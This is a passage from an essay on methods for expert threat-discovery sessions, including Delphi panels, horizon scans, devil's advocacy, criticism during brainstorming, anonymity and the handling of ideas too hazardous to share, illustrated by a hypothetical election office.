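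Experts may also reject good ideas that don't resemble their own. In a study by Paul Nutt that OBrien describes, groups of experts and groups of health-care consumers drew up health plans using the nominal group technique. The experts' plans were of considerably higher quality. The consumers' plans were more innovative, but the experts found them unacceptable. The experts may have been right, since an innovative plan can still be bad. Keeping doubtful entries does less harm in a threat discovery session, because they take little effort to check.

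### Rating a given list of AI risks

The largest recent Delphi study of AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), started from a finished list of 24 risks. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated the risks, gave reasons, read their peers' responses and could revise their ratings. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) within five years above 10 per cent if organisations carry on as usual. With practical countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10 per cent.

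These figures summarise the experts' beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. The study's purpose was to help governments decide where to look first, and the figures can do that. But because the 24 risks came from an earlier synthesis of 74 frameworks, rating them can't reveal a missing route. That synthesis sorted most of 1,725 documented risks into 24 categories, or roughly 70 to a category. Even if the clerk's flood were among the 1,725, readers would learn almost nothing about it from a rating for its whole category.

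The scoring form can also filter out risks that don't fit its columns. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the form had no column for harm to an AI system. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, and several replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than how much they thought the risk mattered. The main chart left that risk out. At the election office, a form with columns only for deaths and money would similarly have no place to score the main effect of a route that keeps people from voting.

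### Collecting items first

Other expert exercises start by gathering items. Before a workshop on AI and crime in February 2019, the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London collected examples from research, news and fiction. Over two days, 31 delegates from universities, companies, the police and government ranked the crimes in small groups, and they could add their own. They ended with 18 categories of threat.

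The delegates heard the organisers' examples first, so the threats they added may have resembled those examples. The scoring also favoured threats that looked feasible at the time, since a crime needed to be both harmful and likely to succeed to rank highly. Such a ranking goes out of date as AI improves, so a convenor should keep the low-ranked entries and revisit them.

Horizon scans, systematic searches for emerging opportunities and threats, go further by making every participant supply items. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) used a method related to Delphi that doesn't aim for consensus. Its 38 participants each submitted two to five issues that were "novel, plausible and high-impact", which left 83 issues after the organisers merged duplicates. The participants scored each issue anonymously and said whether they had heard of it before, and the 41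 highest-scoring issues went to a workshop.

At least two participants researched each of the 41 issues beforehand. At the workshop, the person who had proposed an issue stayed silent until three others had spoken. The group discussed each issue for about ten minutes, and participants then scored it again privately. The 20 highest-scoring issues formed the final list.

The final 20 included 9 of the 20 issues that had scored highest in the first round and 11 of the 21 ranked below them, so a high first score gave no advantage among the issues that the group discussed. Kemp and colleagues conclude that discussion changed people's minds. Part of the change may also have come from a different set of people giving the second scores, because only 25 of the 38 participants came to the workshop.

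Either way, the result casts doubt on the first cut, which removed nearly half the issues before anyone had discussed them. The scores used to make that cut turned out to predict little about how the remaining issues did after discussion, so some of the discarded issues might have done just as well after ten minutes' explanation. The organisers had a practical reason to cut, since discussing even 41 issues for ten minutes each takes almost seven hours. A convenor with less time could ask for a written paragraph on each unfamiliar route before anyone scores it.

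A panel's results also depend on what its scores reward. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, at least 369 people helped to generate 81 issues, and 20 core participants scored them from 1 to 1,000. Well-known issues got low scores however serious they were, and the highest scores went to little-known issues likely to have large effects. Under that rule, the clerk's entry would score higher because the panel didn't know about the busy week, provided that her description convinced them it was serious.

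How broadly an issue is worded can also distort its score. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, which reports an earlier scan with 27 participants, notes that a very broad issue typically scores higher than a single specific one because it includes many narrower issues. "Attacks on election administration" would therefore tend to score higher than the paperwork flood, although only the flood is specific enough for someone to write a test.

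### Designs that preserve disagreement

Murray Turoff introduced a different kind of panel in 1969, the policy Delphi, which he describes in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*. It aims to bring out the strongest opposing views on an issue, and to make sure that every option is on the table before a committee decides. Some sponsors even ask for a design that makes consensus harder to reach. Turoff lists six phases:

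1. Formulate the issue.
2. Set out the options.
3. Find out where people agree and disagree.
4. Ask for the reasons behind the disagreements.
5. Have the group evaluate those reasons.
6. Have it evaluate the options again.

Several of his rules would help the clerk. The rating scales have no neutral point, but people can always answer "no judgement". If the other specialists use that answer, they don't lower the rating of a route they know nothing about. Before the next vote, the organisers also ask for more comments on items that split the panel or that only a few people felt able to judge. The flood would therefore get more attention because so few people understood it.

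Turoff also recommends the planner Jerry Schneider's measure of polarisation, which adds up the differences between the average ratings of every pair of subgroups. Organisers can also apply it to individuals, but then it easily misses a lone expert's high rating. If six specialists rate a route 5 and six rate it 2, 36 pairs of people differ by 3 points, for a total of 108. If only the clerk rates it 5 and the other eleven rate it 2, just 11 pairs differ, for a total of 33. The convenor should therefore also flag any route that even one specialist rates very high.

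A policy Delphi takes a lot of work. Turoff estimates that the second questionnaire contains five to ten times as much material as the first. To save rounds, organisers often write the first list of options themselves and let the panel add to it, but Turoff concedes that the additions don't get the same treatment as the original items. In a threat discovery session the panel's additions matter most, so it's better to start without a list and accept an extra round.

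Turoff designed the method for policy questions, on which he thought there were no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". Whether a flood of letters could overwhelm an election office is at least partly a question of fact. Once the panel has exposed the disagreement, checking how many letters the office can process in its busiest week would do more to resolve it than another round of ratings.

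### Language models as panellists

A three-round Delphi study with human experts usually takes three or four months, and the experts' time is expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces the experts with language models. In the full procedure, several copies of a model take on different expert roles, estimate a quantity and give reasons. Another copy writes an anonymised summary of the answers, and the panel estimates again.

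To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz had panels predict how often particular AI systems succeed on three published sets of cybersecurity tasks. This test used five panellists and a single round, so it gives little evidence of what the exchange of views adds. Predictions from the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated at .91 to .98 with the true success rates. Most of the accuracy disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and the tasks, which shows that the panels had been using real information about the systems, not just patterns in the numbers.

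Lorenz and Fritz also used model panels to repeat three studies that had used human experts, this time with two rounds, and the panels agreed with the humans on most quantities. The largest differences were in long-range projections and open-ended counts, where the human panels were also least certain. One difference arose because the question was ambiguous. After rewording it, they could run the panel again, which few organisations could afford to do with human experts.

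Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well estimate better. But in every test, a person had already chosen what to estimate. The work supports using a model panel to rate routes that the specialists have listed, or to re-rate them when the evidence changes. It doesn't test whether the panel would identify the routes itself.

*A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, conducted by 14 professionals, points out that human experts can supply information that isn't online yet and spot issues that have no established search terms. A model panel could estimate how many letters would overwhelm the office in its busy week, but perhaps only after the clerk had mentioned that week.

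## Does an appointed devil's advocate bring out new scenarios?

An appointed devil's advocate probably brings out few new scenarios. Convenors appoint one when everyone seems to agree and they want somebody to object anyway. The role can help a group judge a plan, but people who know that a critic is only playing a part tend to defend what they already think. A colleague who really disagrees does more to widen their thinking.

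### Attacking a plan or arguing for another

In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup must attack a proposal. In dialectical inquiry, people argue for opposed plans and then build a final plan from the debate. *A Study of Comparative Effectiveness of Problem-Solving Technologies* (Chanin, Wulwick and Shapiro, 1984) sets out the steps of both methods.

| Step | Devil's advocacy | Dialectical inquiry |
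|---|---|---|
| 1 | A planning group writes a plan | Members write separate, conflicting plans |
| 2 | The group presents it to management | Members debate the plans |
| 3 | Management criticises it | Members combine them into a final plan |
| 4 | The group writes a final plan | – |

The management researcher Richard Cosier pointed out in 1981 that dialectical inquiry, unlike devil's advocacy, requires somebody to specify an alternative. A devil's advocate only has to find faults, and can do that to a list of threats without adding any new ones.

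Suppose the twelve specialists decide that the main threat to the election office is an intrusion into the voter register. A devil's advocate could fulfil the role just by arguing that the office keeps good backups. In dialectical inquiry, a second subgroup would have to start from an opposite assumption, such as an attacker who never breaks into a computer, and work out what that attacker would do. That could lead them to the scenario in which the clerk is flooded with paperwork.

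### Better decisions, but not more possibilities

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both methods with consensus-seeking in a 1986 laboratory study of groups making strategic business decisions. Groups that used either method made better recommendations, based on better assumptions, than groups that sought consensus. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But the consensus groups were more satisfied and more eager to keep working together.

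Studies disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro), 25 groups worked on a complex planning task, and devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found devil's advocacy more effective than only giving decision-makers an expert's plan. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies and found that devil's advocacy did better in experiments, while dialectical inquiry did better in case and field studies. The experiments mostly used students and the field studies used managers, but Chanin and colleagues note that many of the field studies had no control groups and relied on the opinions of participants or researchers.

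Chanin and colleagues also compared both methods with the nominal group technique and Delphi. They had 94 business students run 24 firms in a computer game for three simulated years, with six firms using each method. All six dialectical firms finished in the top half of their industry, compared with three of the devil's advocacy firms, two of the nominal group technique firms and one of the Delphi firms. Devil's advocacy was not significantly better than the nominal group technique. The Delphi teams had only one round of feedback.

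None of these results measures how many new possibilities a group found. Profit in a business game is an especially indirect measure. The quality of assumptions is more direct, because an assumption like "the office can ignore suspicious letters" hides a threat that somebody may find by questioning it. But a group can examine its assumptions well and still end up with a single plan.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, also found that groups using either conflict method did better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. Beating the average member is easy when the task is to list threats, because pooling members' separate lists is enough to do it.

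*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984) reports an experiment in which people had to produce alternative strategies for a company. The effects depended on the medium. Devil's advocacy had an effect when presented in writing, while dialectical inquiry and an expert's ordinary advice had effects when presented on videotape. Since advice without any conflict also had an effect, the experiment gives little reason to attribute the effects to conflict.

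### When the critic doesn't mean it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks a role-player can't replace a person who really disagrees. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes two experiments she and her colleagues at Berkeley published in 2001.

In the first, groups of four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. The researchers chose a case in which everyone favoured a low sum, and they wrote the messages each participant received, supposedly from the other three. Two of the others always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere critic and the appointed one made the same arguments.

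Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, as opposed to paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides about equally. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their original position, and the exercise seems to have helped them convince themselves that it was right.

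The second experiment is closer to a threat discovery session, because the researchers counted solutions. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, had groups discuss a management problem for eight rounds and then asked each person for as many solutions as possible. They tested three versions of the devil's advocate:

- the group didn't know what the advocate really thought;
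- the group knew that the advocate disagreed with the assigned position;
- the group knew that the advocate agreed with it.

None of the three versions of the devil's advocate significantly changed the number or quality of solutions. Only sincere dissent led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. The third version is the most informative because its advocate made the same arguments as the sincere dissenter, and everybody knew she believed them. She differed only in that the experimenter had asked her to play the part.

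Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently from a sincere dissenter because they can't change the mind of someone who is acting. A sincere dissenter also takes a social risk, which may make the others wonder whether they have missed something.

These experiments come from one research group, and the participants were responding to a script. But *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) provides related evidence from 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real differences of opinion within a group did more than devil's advocacy to keep it from looking mainly for information that supported its favourite option.

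A convenor could therefore look for disagreements that already exist. Before the session, she could ask each specialist privately which part of the election office's work is most exposed. If the clerk says the post room and the security engineer says the voter register, she has two sincere dissenters and doesn't need to appoint anyone.

### Telling a whole group to argue

Another option is to invite everyone to criticise, which goes against Osborn's rule. Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues tested this with 52 groups in California and 39 in Paris in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (2004). Each group had five students, one of whom only took notes. The others had 20 minutes to suggest ways to reduce local traffic congestion.

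The experimenters gave some groups only the task. They also told the rest that the best way to find good solutions is to find many, and that they should say anything that came to mind. They then told half of these groups not to criticise one another's ideas, and the other half to debate and even criticise them. After the discussion, everyone privately wrote down any ideas they had kept to themselves and any new ones.

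| Average number of ideas | Task only | Told not to criticise | Told to debate and criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per group, United States | 19.78 | 23.65 | 24.82 |
| Per group, France | 15.50 | 18.29 | 21.00 |
| Written afterwards per person, United States | 0.92 | 1.68 | 2.06 |
| Written afterwards per person, France | 1.75 | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| Total per person, both countries | 5.79 | 6.85 | 7.44 |

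In both countries, the debating groups had significantly more ideas than the groups that heard only the task. But the debating groups had also received the advice about quantity and speaking freely, so this difference doesn't show that criticism helped. Only the comparison between the last two columns isolates the effect of criticism, and it shows no reliable difference in the number of ideas per group, either in each country or in the combined data.

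Debate did score significantly higher on the combined total per person, which adds a quarter of the group's ideas to the ideas each person produced later. But the researchers treated each person as a separate observation, even though the four people in a group took part in the same discussion and shared the same group score. The difference is therefore less certain than the published test suggests.

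The experiment is decent evidence that permission to criticise doesn't reduce the number of ideas much, and weak evidence that it increases the number. The researchers didn't rate the ideas. They also didn't include people working apart, so a debating group could still have fewer ideas than a nominal group.

The conflict with Osborn is also smaller than it looks, because his rule only postpones criticism. Berkun also objects, in *In Defense of Brainstorming*, that the student groups had no leader, only a short list of instructions.

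### Two later tests

Nemeth's own laboratory didn't find an advantage for criticism when it returned to the traffic problem. Feinberg and Nemeth (2008), in *The "Rules" of Brainstorming*, tested 141 students in groups of three. Groups told to criticise averaged 41.06 ideas and groups told not to averaged 45.82. Neither this difference nor the difference in creativity was statistically significant.

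The wording of the instructions mattered slightly more. Each group's three best ideas averaged 3.76 out of 5 for creativity when the experimenters called the instructions "suggestions" and 3.60 when they called them "rules". Neither score differed significantly from that of groups without instructions. A convenor loses nothing by calling her instructions suggestions, but it is unlikely to help much.

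A field experiment by Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta, *Cooperative Criticism*, may explain why the results vary. It covered 100 brainstorming sessions about a controversial building project near the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with people who had a stake in the project. The researchers encouraged criticism in about half of the groups and discouraged it in the others. They also told some groups that they only had to produce ideas, and told the rest that they would have to pick the most promising one too. Walsh reports the results in *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?*.

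| The group's job | Effect of encouraging criticism on number of ideas | Effect on rated creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Produce ideas | 16% more | 17% higher |
| Produce ideas and pick the best one | 16% fewer | 23% lower |

Curhan and colleagues call the first arrangement cooperative and the second competitive. They found the same pattern in a laboratory negotiation where everyone received identical criticism, so harsher criticism alone doesn't seem to explain why competitive groups do worse.

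This experiment is probably the most useful of those on criticism for the election session, because its participants cared about the outcome. It suggests that the convenor shouldn't ask the specialists to choose the top five threats at the meeting where they are still adding to the list, because once they have to choose, an objection to the ballot printer's idea also helps somebody else's idea win.

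### New thoughts or permission to speak?

Nemeth and colleagues offer two main explanations for how debate could help. They favour the first, that hearing opposing views may prompt new thoughts. The second is that an invitation to criticise may let people say things they would otherwise hold back out of politeness or fear of being judged.

The ideas that people wrote down after the traffic discussions offer a rough test of two explanations. If debate mainly makes people candid, debaters should have had fewer unspoken ideas left over. In the American groups, they had more than people given only the task, although some debaters may not have had a turn to speak. If criticism prompts new thoughts, debaters should have had more new ideas afterwards than people told not to criticise, but there was no reliable difference. The French results don't clearly support either explanation.

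The 2001 experiment on solutions fits the first explanation better. People wrote their solutions individually after the discussion, so they had less need of permission to speak, yet sincere dissent still increased the number of solutions. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues also found, in *Group-level integrative complexity*, that dissent led groups of four students to distinguish more perspectives on a problem. Recapping the discussion step by step helped the groups connect those perspectives, as the clerk and the model builder need to do.

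Criticism may also draw out knowledge that only one person has. Nemeth and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir in which a norm of critical thinking improved group decisions and a norm of consensus did not. Groups with the critical norm placed more value on information that only some members had.

The explanations lead to different advice. If debate helps because it lets people speak candidly, private writing should achieve much of the same effect without an argument. But if it helps by prompting new thoughts, the specialists need to encounter views that somebody really holds, and a convenor who only collects private lists would miss the benefit.

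On either account, objections can wait until the specialists have written their first lists. While writing alone, they have no proposal to attack and need nobody's permission. An early objection could also lead the specialists to drop a scenario before anyone has worked out its steps.

Once the lists are written, the convenor could ask anyone who objects to a route to say what an attacker would do instead. If the security engineer argues that the office would set the letters aside, he would have to consider which paperwork it can't set aside, and the clerk could tell him. This borrows the useful part of dialectical inquiry, the requirement to propose an alternative, though none of these experiments tested that requirement on lists of threats.

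If all twelve specialists agree and the convenor still wants a devil's advocate, she should ask that person to argue that the list is incomplete, rather than dispute its entries. The advocate can then succeed only by naming a missing route. The others may defend their list, as Nemeth's participants defended their verdicts, but the convenor can add the route without waiting for them to change their minds.

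## Do people hold back ideas that are dangerous to say?

People can hold back many of their ideas when they expect others to judge them, but nobody seems to have tested whether specialists do this with real threats. Hiding people's names, the usual remedy, has helped less in experiments than one might expect. Anonymity also doesn't help when a specialist stays silent because the idea could cause harm or because a contract forbids her to share it.

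### Four reasons for silence

A specialist who has thought of a threat may keep it to herself for at least four reasons.

| Reason | Example from the election session | Does hiding names help? |
|---|---|---|
| Looking foolish | The ballot printer thinks the security engineers will find his idea naive | Yes, if nobody can guess who wrote it |
| Looking malicious or disloyal | The former clerk worries that she will seem to be exposing her old colleagues | Yes, if nobody can guess who wrote it |
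| Spreading a harmful idea | A model builder worries that the list will leak and an attacker will use it | No, because the idea is just as harmful without a name |
| Law or contract | The voter records manager has promised not to discuss how the office stores its data | No, because the promise still applies |

Evaluation apprehension is the fear of what others will think, including that they will see you as foolish, malicious or disloyal. Nearly all the experiments are about this fear. A model builder may also say nothing because he worries about a leak rather than his reputation, and he may be right to do so.

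### Judges behind a mirror

Diehl and Stroebe, who traced most of the loss in talking groups to production blocking, also tested the fear of judgement by itself. In their second experiment, 36 male psychology students sat alone and spoke their ideas into a microphone for 15 minutes on each of two topics. Some had no reason to expect an audience. Others were told that judges behind a one-way mirror would rate their ideas, or that psychology classes would watch a video of them.

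Half of the students worked on harmless topics. The other half worked on controversial topics, which required them to argue for something they opposed and expected their fellow students to oppose. Specialists who list threats do something similar when they take an attacker's side.

| Topic | No audience | Classes would watch the video | Judges behind a mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the number of guest workers (controversial) | 32.67 ideas | 14.50 | 20.50 |
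| Increasing economic growth (controversial) | 45.67 | 24.00 | 29.00 |
| Improving life in the suburbs (harmless) | 62.67 | 36.50 | 31.33 |
| Improving television entertainment (harmless) | 45.17 | 28.33 | 21.83 |

Expecting judgement cut the number of ideas by an average of 44 per cent on the controversial topics and 45 per cent on the harmless ones, so there was no sign that controversy made the fear worse overall. The largest fall was on the topic of guest workers, from 32.67 ideas to 14.50. The experiment had only six students for each combination of audience and type of topic, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two types of topic.

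Students who expected to be judged didn't report feeling less comfortable than the others, so a convenor may learn very little by asking the specialists whether they feel comfortable.

Diehl and Stroebe counted ideas but didn't record which kinds went missing. If people drop ideas at random, a session might lose dull ideas along with important ones. But if they drop the ideas that feel riskiest to say, it could lose mainly the threats that are most important to find.

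### Being counted and being judged

The third experiment tested whether this fear depends on individual assessment. Sixty-four students worked on the same question as the Tübingen schoolboys. As before, they either talked or worked apart, with individual or collective assessment. This time, half of them also expected both the judges and the classroom video. Each figure in the table is an average of two groups.

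| | No audience | Judges and classroom video |
|---|---|---|
| Working apart, individual assessment | 102.00 ideas | 66.00 |
| Working apart, collective assessment | 82.00 | 78.00 |
| Talking, individual assessment | 52.50 | 40.00 |
| Talking, collective assessment | 34.50 | 36.00 |

Expecting judgement significantly reduced students' output only when they also expected to be assessed individually. They seem to have worried little about judges who would see only a group's combined ideas.

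The students who produced the most ideas worked apart, knew that someone would count their individual ideas, and did not expect to be judged. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that counting each person's ideas encourages people to produce more, while judging the ideas makes them worry about quality. A convenor could try to get the first effect without the second by having an assistant check that each specialist has handed in a full list, then remove the names before anyone rates the entries.

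Other researchers haven't always found that people produce fewer ideas when they think they are being judged. Maginn and Harris (1980) also told people working alone that judges were listening behind a mirror, and the number of ideas did not fall significantly. Diehl and Stroebe suspected that the topics, saving petrol and having extra thumbs, were too harmless to make anyone nervous. But their own students had fewer ideas when judged, even about television, so this explanation is weak.

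Osten (1992), in *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking*, also found no significant loss, although students who expected observers and a videotape felt more closely evaluated than the others (4.46 against 3.43 on a seven-point scale). The topics were again trivial (extra thumbs and uses for a brick), and the students may not have been worried enough to hold back ideas.

So the fear of judgement can cut output by nearly half, but it doesn't always. The effect might well be larger among specialists, because the other people at the election session may later review a specialist's work or decide whether to hire her, while a stranger behind a mirror has little power over a student. Diehl and Stroebe doubted that group members would be more frightening than outside judges, because the rules of brainstorming forbid members to criticise, but those rules apply only during the session.

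### A room full of experts

Specialists are especially likely to fear offering ideas in front of experts. Collaros and Anderson studied this fear in a 1969 experiment that Diehl and Stroebe describe. They told some people that everyone else in their brainstorming group had experience of such groups, told others that one unnamed member did, and told the rest nothing about experience. People who thought everyone else was experienced had the fewest ideas, and people who had been told nothing had the most. Those who believed that experienced members were present also reported feeling more inhibited and more reluctant to offer ideas.

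Diehl and Stroebe propose free riding as another explanation. A person who thinks the others are better qualified may decide that the group doesn't need her ideas. Free riding would also explain Maginn and Harris's result, because people working alone can't leave the work to others. It explains the reported inhibition less well, though people may not know why they kept quiet. Both explanations could be partly right.

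Giving each specialist a part of the office's work that nobody else covers should reduce free riding, but the ballot printer may still feel foolish talking about computers in front of a security engineer.

A convenor can reduce both problems in the introductions. If everyone begins by listing degrees and job titles, the session will resemble the condition in which people had the fewest ideas. She could instead introduce each specialist by the part of the election office's work they know best, so that the ballot printer learns that the others need him but not how distinguished they are.

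### Does hiding names help?

Pinsonneault and Heppel (1997), in *Anonymity in Group Support Systems Research*, call the evidence on whether anonymity helps people speak freely inconclusive. They describe the expectation that it should help in theory, because people can't lose face over an idea that nobody can trace to them.

The best summary is *Social processes and group decision making* (Postmes and Lea, 2000), a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 1,432 people. All the groups communicated by computer, and in most of the studies the software either showed or hid the writers' names. The table gives correlations with anonymity, so a positive number means that anonymous groups had more of what was measured.

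| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with anonymity |
|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 10 | .12 (not significant) |
| Decision quality | 8 | −.02 (not significant) |
| Total number of statements | 9 | .17 |
| Critical remarks | 6 | .51 |

Anonymity clearly made people more critical, but it didn't reliably give them more ideas. The increase in criticism was large only in groups whose members had met or could see one another. Twelve specialists around a table can see one another, so they might criticize the clerk's entry more harshly if everyone is anonymous.

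Criticism doesn't necessarily reduce the number of ideas. In *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups*, Connolly, Jessup and Valacich (1990) placed an accomplice in each group who typed either critical or supportive comments. Anonymous groups with a critic produced the largest number of original solutions. Named groups with a supporter produced the fewest but were the most satisfied. The average rarity of solutions did not differ between conditions.

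Jessup, Connolly and Galegher also found that anonymous people were more likely to add to other people's ideas (*The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task*). That could help specialists fill in the missing steps of a route.

### Testing the remedy on people who aren't afraid

Many of the experiments tested anonymity on people who had nothing to fear, so it couldn't do much for them. In *The effect of anonymity on electronic meetings*, Aiken and Rebman (2000) had 48 business students discuss campus parking in groups of eight. Members of named groups wrote 5.06 comments each on average, compared with 2.75 in anonymous groups and 2.69 in groups where each comment carried a user number. The difference was not statistically significant. The students rated their fear of criticism at only 2 out of 7, and Aiken and Rebman attribute the result to the uncontroversial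 topic.

The most recent experiments have the same limitation. In *The impact of mixed-anonymity on brainstorming performance*, Wöllner, Schweisfurth and Brem (2026) asked students working alone to suggest new products or services, such as snacks for other students. They compared full anonymity and full naming with a mixture, in which people write anonymously but the organisers later name whoever wrote the three best ideas. They hoped the mixture would reduce fear without encouraging people to slack off.

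The two experiments gave different results for novelty. In the first, 216 students each worked under full anonymity, full naming or a mixture of the two. The number, novelty and usefulness of their ideas did not differ significantly between arrangements, and the average number of ideas from anonymous and named students differed by less than a tenth of an idea. In the second, 192 students each tried all three arrangements. Their ideas were more novel under the mixture, by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with full anonymity and by 0.28 compared with full naming. The number and usefulness of ideas again showed no clear difference.

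The second design is better at detecting small effects because it compares each student with themselves. But the experiments also differed in who rated the ideas, with people rating them in the first and OpenAI's GPT-4 in the second. Less fear can't explain the gain in novelty, since students reported more fear under the mixture than under full anonymity. Hope for recognition may explain it.

In both experiments, students who reported more fear had fewer ideas, which is consistent with fear holding people back. But the average fear score was below 3 out of 7, so anonymity had little fear to reduce.

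The mixture would also be a poor choice for a threat discovery session. Recognition for a snack idea is pleasant, but the clerk may not want to be known for working out how to paralyse her old office. The convenor should ask before naming her, however good the entry is.

### Sensitive topics

Experiments on sensitive topics should be more informative, but there are few of them and their results conflict. Cooper and colleagues (1998) found that people in anonymous electronic groups proposed more controversial ideas. Of the studies Postmes and Lea combined, this one most strongly supported the claim that anonymity increases the number of ideas, but it was nearly an outlier.

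The study also used an unusually mild form of identification, labeling comments in the identified groups with only the writer's terminal number. Postmes and Lea suggest that the key factor may be whether readers can tell one writer's comments from another's, even if they don't know the names. User numbers made no such difference in Aiken and Rebman's study, but the topic there was parking, which is low-risk. Until somebody tests this properly, the convenor should avoid numbering the specialists and should mix their entries together.

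In *Electronic Brainstorming*, Pinsonneault and colleagues (1999) compared talking groups, anonymous and named electronic groups, and people working alone ("nominal groups"), on topics that were more or less socially sensitive. Overall, the nominal groups produced significantly more ideas than any of the others. They did at least as well even in conditions that should have favoured electronic groups.

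These results don't settle whether anonymity helps people say sensitive things, but they are no reason for a convenor to stop using separate lists when the topic is sensitive.

### Colleagues can often guess

Removing names from comments doesn't always hide who wrote them. Hayne, Pollard and Rice (2003), in *Identification of Comment Authorship in Anonymous Group Support Systems*, had 124 business students in 32 groups of three to five discuss workplace ethics, including keeping secret records on employees and reading their email. After typing anonymously for 45 minutes, the students tried to work out who had written what.

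When participants guessed who had written a comment, they were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent by chance. They could leave a comment blank if they weren't sure, and the figure falls to 43 per cent if blanks count as errors. Jokes were the easiest comments to trace, and people who had communicated more with the group beforehand guessed better. In a related field study of seven groups with 13 to 26 members, people were right only 12 per cent of the time, which was still twice the rate expected by chance.

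Twelve specialists might be much better than those larger groups at guessing who wrote an entry, because each of them knows different things. If an entry mentions the week when the office has no spare capacity, everyone will guess that the clerk wrote it. Anonymity is therefore weakest for entries that depend on rare knowledge, and losing those entries would hurt the session most. The security engineers would be much harder to identify, because either could have written the other's entries.

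Including a second former clerk would make it harder to tell which of the two wrote an entry, and would help to estimate how many routes are still missing. The convenor could also have an assistant rewrite all the entries in the same plain style, though this won't disguise what they are about. The assistant should show each specialist the new version privately, in case it has lost an important step.

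### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have asked specialists for real threats and measured what they withheld. The closest research covers parts of the question.

One part of this question is whether people will write down harmful ideas at all. Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley introduced the term "malevolent creativity" in 2008 for creativity that people use to harm others deliberately. In a common task, researchers ask people for original ways to take revenge on someone who treated them unfairly. Many people supply such ideas, which suggests that a direct request makes them less afraid of looking malicious. But these studies mostly measure who has harmful ideas, and seldom what people decide to leave out. The tasks also involve petty revenge, which puts nobody's career or public service at risk.

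Interviews and surveys better reflect the pressures that specialists face. Kempner and colleagues interviewed 41 American researchers for *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005) about what they felt unable to study or publish. Many felt constrained by formal rules, but unspoken social limits seemed to affect them more. In 2008, Kempner reported a survey of 82 researchers whose government grants had come under political attack. Many had removed sensitive words from later applications, and some had dropped topics.

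These studies show that experts do censor themselves, and that social pressure can matter as much as law. They can't show how often experts would do so in a closed session whose organiser has asked for uncomfortable ideas. People whose grants have come under attack may also be more cautious than most.

A convenor could collect some evidence herself by asking specialists, at the end of the session, to tick anonymously whether they had left anything out and for which of the four reasons, without saying what it was. If five people tick "could be harmful to share", the list has gaps that another hour of brainstorming won't fill. Some people may not admit even this much, so the count would probably be too low.

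### When silence may be right

Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* examines the risks of spreading true information that could cause harm or help somebody cause it. Detailed designs are an obvious example, but Bostrom warns that a general idea can be hazardous without any details, and that just drawing attention to an idea can be too. An attacker may have thousands of possibilities, and learning which one worries experts would save a lot of searching.

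A specialist who stays silent for this reason may be protecting the election office. Anonymity could even make her more reluctant if it hides who else is in the discussion. She needs to know who will read the entry, where the convenor will store it and who can copy it.

But she may misjudge the danger. Attackers may have known about the route for years, in which case her silence only keeps it from the defenders. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), Lewis and colleagues recommend thinking about such hazards before the work begins, weighing how much the information would help good and bad actors, and releasing it in the way that most favours defenders. The same steps would suit a threat discovery session. She shouldn't have to judge the danger alone.

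Before the session, the convenor could name one trusted person whom specialists can consult about an idea that may be unsafe to share. The specialist would write only a broad heading on the shared list, such as "overloading the office's post", and decide with the trusted person who needs the details. If each reader had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the risk of a leak would be about 11 per cent if all twelve saw the details and 2 per cent if only two did.

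The 1 per cent figure is invented. Secrecy also has a drawback, because nobody will work out the rest of the route if the clerk's details go to only two people and neither knows what language models can write. The trusted person should therefore choose readers for what they could add as well as for their discretion.

Legal limits on disclosure need a solution other than anonymity. If the voter records manager has promised not to describe the office's systems, describing them anonymously still breaks that promise. To get permission for a particular disclosure, he would also have to identify himself to the person who grants it.

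The convenor should ask about such limits when she invites people, while there is still time to get written permission from their employers. Permission to give general descriptions, without supplier names or technical details, may be enough. If an employer refuses, she should record that the session could not cover the subject. Otherwise, a later reader who doesn't see it on the list may think the specialists found nothing there.

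## Do groups keep or discard their unusual ideas?

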